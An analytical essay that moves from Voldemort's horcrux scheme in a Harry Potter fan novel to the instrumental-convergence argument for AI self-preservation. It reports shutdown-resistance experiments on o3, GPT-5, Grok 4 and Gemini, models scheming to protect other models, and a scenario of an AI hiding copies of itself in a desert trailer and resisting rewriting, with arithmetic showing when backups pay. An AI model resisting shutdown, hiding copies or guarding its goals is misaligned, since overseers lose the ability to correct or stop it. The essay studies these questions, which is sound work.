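Voldemort had protected his existence and assumed that everything else would follow from it. The various plans against him would have affected him in different ways:

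| Plan | Does he still exist? | Can he act? | Are his memories intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill his body | Yes | Yes, in a new body | Yes |
| Put him in an ordinary prison | Yes | Yes, after killing himself | Yes |
| Destroy the horcruxes on Earth, then kill him | Yes, on Pioneer 11 | No | Yes |
| Seal him outside time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Torture him into insanity | Yes | Hardly | Damaged |
| Erase his memories | Yes | Yes | Mostly gone |
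| Turn him into an emerald | Yes | No, while the spell lasts | Yes |

Harry combined the last two. If the emerald turns back into a man, he will probably not remember being Voldemort. The horcruxes should not contain those memories either, because they stay up to date.

The fate of Voldemort's aims is less clear. Harry erased the memories behind his grudges and plans, but left his skills and some bad habits of thought. Without those memories, Voldemort might never decide to rule Britain, or he might slowly return to that goal. Harry thinks what remains of Voldemort's spirit is now not very different from his own.

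This raises the question of whether Voldemort survived. In a separate thread on chapter 118, also called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015), readers asked how erasing him differed morally from killing him. One reader saw why the distinction mattered for the horcruxes, but not for Harry's reluctance to kill. In the novel, Harry weeps because Professor Quirrell is gone. The spell did not replace Voldemort with a copy, so there may still be continuity of self, but the remaining mind has lost almost everything he made horcruxes to keep.

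### Could he have designed it better?

Voldemort could have prevented some of this. His horcruxes took effect only when he died, so he could have added a safeguard that took effect when he went missing. He could have left a horcrux of the old kind with a servant, with orders to use it if Voldemort did not appear for a month. This would have created a new Voldemort even while the first was trapped in a mirror or a ring.

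The old horcrux would also have kept a copy of his memories that Harry could not erase. In computing, replication keeps several copies identical to the original, while a backup stores an earlier version. Replication protects data when a disk breaks, but if somebody deletes a file by mistake, the deletion spreads to every copy. Horcrux 2.0 worked by replication. Voldemort had good reason to prefer it to the old spell, but he could have used both.

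A backup has its own problems. If the original Voldemort were still alive, there would be two of them, and neither could rely on the other. Somebody would also have to decide when to restore the old version. A change in Voldemort's mind might come from an enemy or from something he had learned, and a safeguard that reversed every change would stop him from learning anything.

The copy also might not keep Voldemort's aims. The one he imprinted on Harry in 1981 grew up with kind parents, came to want to end death for everyone, and defeated him.

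No design could have completely removed the danger to Voldemort's freedom. A safeguard has to respond to a particular event, such as a death or a month's silence, and an enemy who knows what triggers it can try to prevent that event. Harry kept Voldemort from dying. If the safeguard had responded to silence, Harry would have had to forge messages or find the servant expecting them in time, which would have been harder but not impossible.

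Voldemort might still have escaped if somebody had come looking for him. But the followers he had summoned to the graveyard were dead, and Harry had arranged Voldemort's severed hands around Hermione's neck so that people would think she had destroyed him. When Harry revealed where Voldemort was, he told Moody and two of Voldemort's other enemies, who had good reason to leave him there.

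## What the scheme shares with the argument that AI systems would protect themselves, 2008–2026

Voldemort made horcruxes because he was afraid to die. Since 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a machine with no fear of death would have reason to take similar precautions. Yudkowsky is one of those writers, and some of his readers suspected that the novel's wizards were AI systems in disguise.

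### Survival as a means to an end

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Survival can be either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an example of survival as an instrumental goal from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose slogan is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If somebody switches it off on the way to the kitchen, the coffee will not arrive, so the robot has a reason to stay on until it has delivered the cup.

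Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), he held that rational agents would converge on the same sub-goals, including self-preservation, because these give an agent the best chance of getting what it wants later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, he wrote that agents with no intrinsic concern for their own survival would still, under fairly wide conditions, "care instrumentally to some degree" about it.

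Yudkowsky wrote his own account in an encyclopedia entry, *Instrumental convergence*. He asks the reader to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor would not know what the builders were making, but could still guess that somebody had built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with almost any project. Roughly, he counts a strategy as convergent if the best plans for at least 90% of possible goals would include it.

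He also warns against the common misreading that a machine would need a survival instinct to protect itself. Air passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a special drive to buy tickets. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will give one up if that leads to checkmate. An agent that values survival only as a means should likewise accept its own destruction whenever that serves its goal better.

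### What a backup is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when such an agent would find something like a horcrux worth making. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, and a 0.2 chance if somebody shuts it down, since others might finish the work. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.3, its overall chance of success without a backup is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2), or 0.69.

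A perfect backup takes over as soon as the original stops, so the chance of success is 0.9 whether or not the original stops. If the time and resources spent making the backup lower that chance by 0.05, it becomes 0.85. This is still 0.16 higher than without a backup, so the agent has a reason to make one even if it places no value on its own existence.

The benefit of the backup is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the difference a shutdown would make. Here that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, well above the 0.05 lost by making the backup. The backup would remain worthwhile until the chance of a shutdown fell to about 7%.

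But suppose a successor would do the job equally well. The agent would then succeed with probability 0.9 without a backup and 0.85 with one, so making the backup would lower its chance of success. The same is true for any successor that would succeed more than about 73% of the time.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about plane fares. A $20,000 ticket from him would get you to San Francisco, but that is a poor reason to buy it if somebody else charges $400. Likewise, to show that an agent would make backups, you have to show that a backup is better than the alternatives, such as training a replacement, and not just better than nothing.

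| Situation | Chance of success without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| A successor would do equally well | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The backup preserves the agent but leaves it unable to act | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The last row is close to Voldemort's position after 1981, when his horcruxes kept him conscious but stranded. An agent that wanted to survive only in order to get something done would have gained nothing from the effort of making them.

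### What Voldemort wanted

Voldemort did receive something, because survival is a final goal for him. To include this in the same arithmetic, suppose an agent values its own survival at *v*, on a scale where achieving its other goal is worth 1. The backup raises its chance of surviving from 0.7 to 1, which is worth 0.3*v*. Even if a successor would do equally well, the agent should make the backup when 0.3*v* is greater than 0.05, which means *v* is greater than one sixth. Voldemort would put *v* far higher than that, so he would make horcruxes however capable his successor was.

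The two kinds of agent would also want different things from a backup. Voldemort was not satisfied with the old horcrux spell because it only made a copy. An agent with a job to do has no such objection, since a copy with the same goals and abilities will finish the work just as well, whether or not it is "really" the same agent. Such an agent could have used the old spell, provided it made new copies often enough to keep them up to date.

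The resemblance is much closer in their methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, in September 2025. On the *Instrumental Convergence* page of its online supplement, they imagine what an AI much cleverer than people would do to secure its future. It would want to survive even without an instinct to do so. They expect it to avoid alarming anyone and to keep copies of itself where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, so that people could not get rid of it by switching off every computer they knew about.

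Like the Pioneer plaque, the trailer survives an event that destroys everything in the usual places. Yudkowsky and Soares also have the AI acquire its own power supply and factories, so it no longer needs people and could survive a pandemic or a nuclear explosion. Voldemort's horcruxes, by contrast, never freed him from needing a living host.

Voldemort did not protect his final goals from change. Bostrom lists such protection as a separate convergent goal, which he called goal-content integrity. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that agents have this goal because an agent is more likely to keep working towards a goal if it still has that goal later. In the supplement, the AI likewise tries to get away from anyone who might rewrite it, and makes sure that any improved version of itself keeps its preferences.

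For an agent with a job to do, a change of goals can be worse than a shutdown. In the example above, others would still finish the work with probability 0.2 after a shutdown. If somebody rewrote the agent to work against its old goal, the chance might fall to 0.05. The agent would then do better to let itself be switched off than to survive in that form, and a perfect backup that copied the change would make matters worse.

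If Voldemort cared only about avoiding death, he might think losing his memories was better than dying, though losing them would not help him rule.

### Readers who looked for an AI in the novel

Some readers had been looking for an AI in the story for years. One argued that the powerful wizards stood for AIs and that Harry was becoming the one that would control everything. Because Yudkowsky thought that an AI without carefully designed constraints would almost certainly cause disaster, this reader expected Harry to destroy the world. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky would never write a parable in which an AI slowly gained power while learning moral lessons from its friends. Harry does not destroy the world in the end, but his vow not to do so shows that the danger was a real part of the plot.

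Another reader thought Quirrell was the more obvious dangerous AI, because he was inhumanly fast and clever and seemed interested in defeating death. *Is Quirrellmort an AI?*, a blog post of 16 January 2013, took this idea literally. It proposed that a magical AI, perhaps copied from a wizard's brain long ago, had possessed Tom Riddle, then moved to the body Quirrell was using, and had also put some or all of itself into Harry. Rowling's books offered some support, since the diary horcrux can hold a conversation, and a character warns against trusting anything that thinks for itself "if you can't see where it keeps its brain".

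The blogger could not explain why anyone would hide a horcrux on a lifeless object such as the space probe. If a horcrux was a copy of a mind, its purpose would be to let the copy live. Chapter 108, which appeared two years later, showed that this was a good objection, because Voldemort had spent nine years without a body.

The final exam comes closest to a direct link with AI. Yudkowsky told readers it was no use suggesting that Harry should "persuade Voldemort to let him out of the box" unless they could work out how. The graveyard scene has no box, and the phrase alludes to a role-playing game that Yudkowsky ran in the early 2000s. One player is an AI sealed inside a computer and able only to send text, and the other is a gatekeeper who has resolved not to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI, won some of the games and refused to publish the conversations.

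The exam also describes Voldemort as having a "utility function" that talking cannot change, which is how a decision theorist would describe an agent's final goals. It then cites Vinge's Principle, the idea that you can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do unless you are just as smart. Yudkowsky uses the same principle in his encyclopedia entry and adds that you may still be able to predict the general kind of thing the smarter mind will do, such as gathering resources.

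None of this makes Voldemort an AI. The joke about the box casts Harry as the AI and Voldemort as the gatekeeper, whereas reading the horcruxes as an AI's backups requires Voldemort to be the AI. The blogger added a note that Yudkowsky had apparently said this was not an AI story, and another reader clearly remembered him saying that nothing in the novel was an allegory for AI, but could not find the source. In the 2025 *HPMOR* interview, Yudkowsky describes the Defence Professor as an "older, wiser, and more evil version" of Harry, which explains the character without reference to machines.

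The comparison between horcruxes and AI backups is natural, since the same man wrote about both, but there is little evidence that he intended it, so it remains an interpretation.

### Would an AI act on the incentive?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that certain resources or powers would make many goals easier to achieve. He objects to the next step in Bostrom's thesis, which infers that if something would help an agent, the agent will probably pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might have several goals too. He also argues that the fear of a catastrophe is justified only if an AI would want power so much that it was willing to disempower humanity permanently to get it.

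Thorstad also examines a theorem published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who tried to prove that most goals favour staying on. In a simplified version of the argument, an agent will end up in one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. It will then prefer shutdown only a quarter of the time. If there are 99 other states, that falls to 1%. The theorem itself compares all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could reach.

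Thorstad replies by adding a place called Dreamland that the agent can never leave. It contains a vast number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same method of counting, most agents should go there and stay, so people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do. The goals that training produces are not random either. A decent person does not become more likely to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road because there are more ways to harm her.

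This is a strong objection to the theorem but a weaker one to the coffee robot argument, because the robot's reason to stay on doesn't depend on how many other goals it might have had. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar reply to J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, who found that random desires would produce only biases towards certain choices. It derives the incentive from what an agent needs to continue its task, whatever the distribution of goals. It also concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

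That is probably the best version of the thesis. In the worked example, the agent has 0.16 to gain from a backup. If it also dislikes deceiving people, it may forgo the backup, but only if that dislike outweighs the gain. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry is compatible with this, because it describes convergence as a default that engineers could deliberately design around. The disagreement is about how reliably training will supply such other goals. Thorstad is optimistic, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality. When he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

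Thorstad makes a better argument in a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). When people ask an AI to shut down, their request is evidence that something has gone wrong, so the AI should revise its estimate of what will happen if it carries on. In the example, the estimate might drop from 0.9 to below 0.2, and then the agent would do better by stopping. But this works only if the agent trusts the people and cares about what worries them, which is why Dumbledore's opposition gave Voldemort no reason to reconsider.

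Researchers have also tried to remove the incentive. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in a small maze without preferring a longer game to a shorter one. In one example, the game lasts two moves, but the agent can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it to collect more coins. The new agents are indifferent, so they press it about half the time and otherwise collect what they can in two moves. Thorstad thinks this gives up too much, because people would often want the agent to carry on and do more good.

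### The shutdown experiments

When Yudkowsky wrote his encyclopedia entry, he thought machine learning in 2016 was far from showing this kind of reasoning. By 2025 researchers were testing language models for it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

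The team then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the team told it to comply even if it could not finish its task, and 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is fair for the runs with the extra instruction, but in the original runs three models resisted about nine times out of ten. His other doubts are more persuasive, since this was a single task and a model that finished its maths would have done no serious harm.

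A Google DeepMind team offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had orders to solve the problems and orders to allow the shutdown, and may not have known which mattered more. The team tried several versions of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each:

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
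| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only inspected its environment first. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without advance warning, its output also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

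The last two rows are the most useful for the comparison with Voldemort. An agent that feared death should resist most when it learns that it will be wiped and replaced, and finishing its maths should not make it more willing to be shut down. These models behaved more like the coffee robot, which has no reason to stay on after delivering the cup. One of the Palisade researchers later agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said the team had never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise attributes such findings to the pursuit of goals by systems that have tools and understand their situation.

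The experiments can be interpreted in different ways. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions can override this reasoning, but they don't show that it was absent, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a future system might find. Another commenter compared the original warning to telling somebody to do a maths test and let go of the pen if anyone tries to take it, which is a clear instruction. An opposing reply argued that the models might have noticed only that this shutdown would interrupt this task, which would not be evidence of a general tendency to protect themselves.

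The objection is right about the logic of the thesis, since a narrow reason to stay on is still an instrumental reason. But the DeepMind team is also right that the test shows little about how strong the tendency is, because a change of wording moves compliance from 7% to 100%. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* proposes avoiding this problem by looking for inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

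In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models in their tests acted to protect other AI models from shutdown, a result that fits the coffee robot example less well. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that companies' prompts hardly ever stressed it. But Dawn Song, who worked on the new tests, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not stressed the models' goals either.
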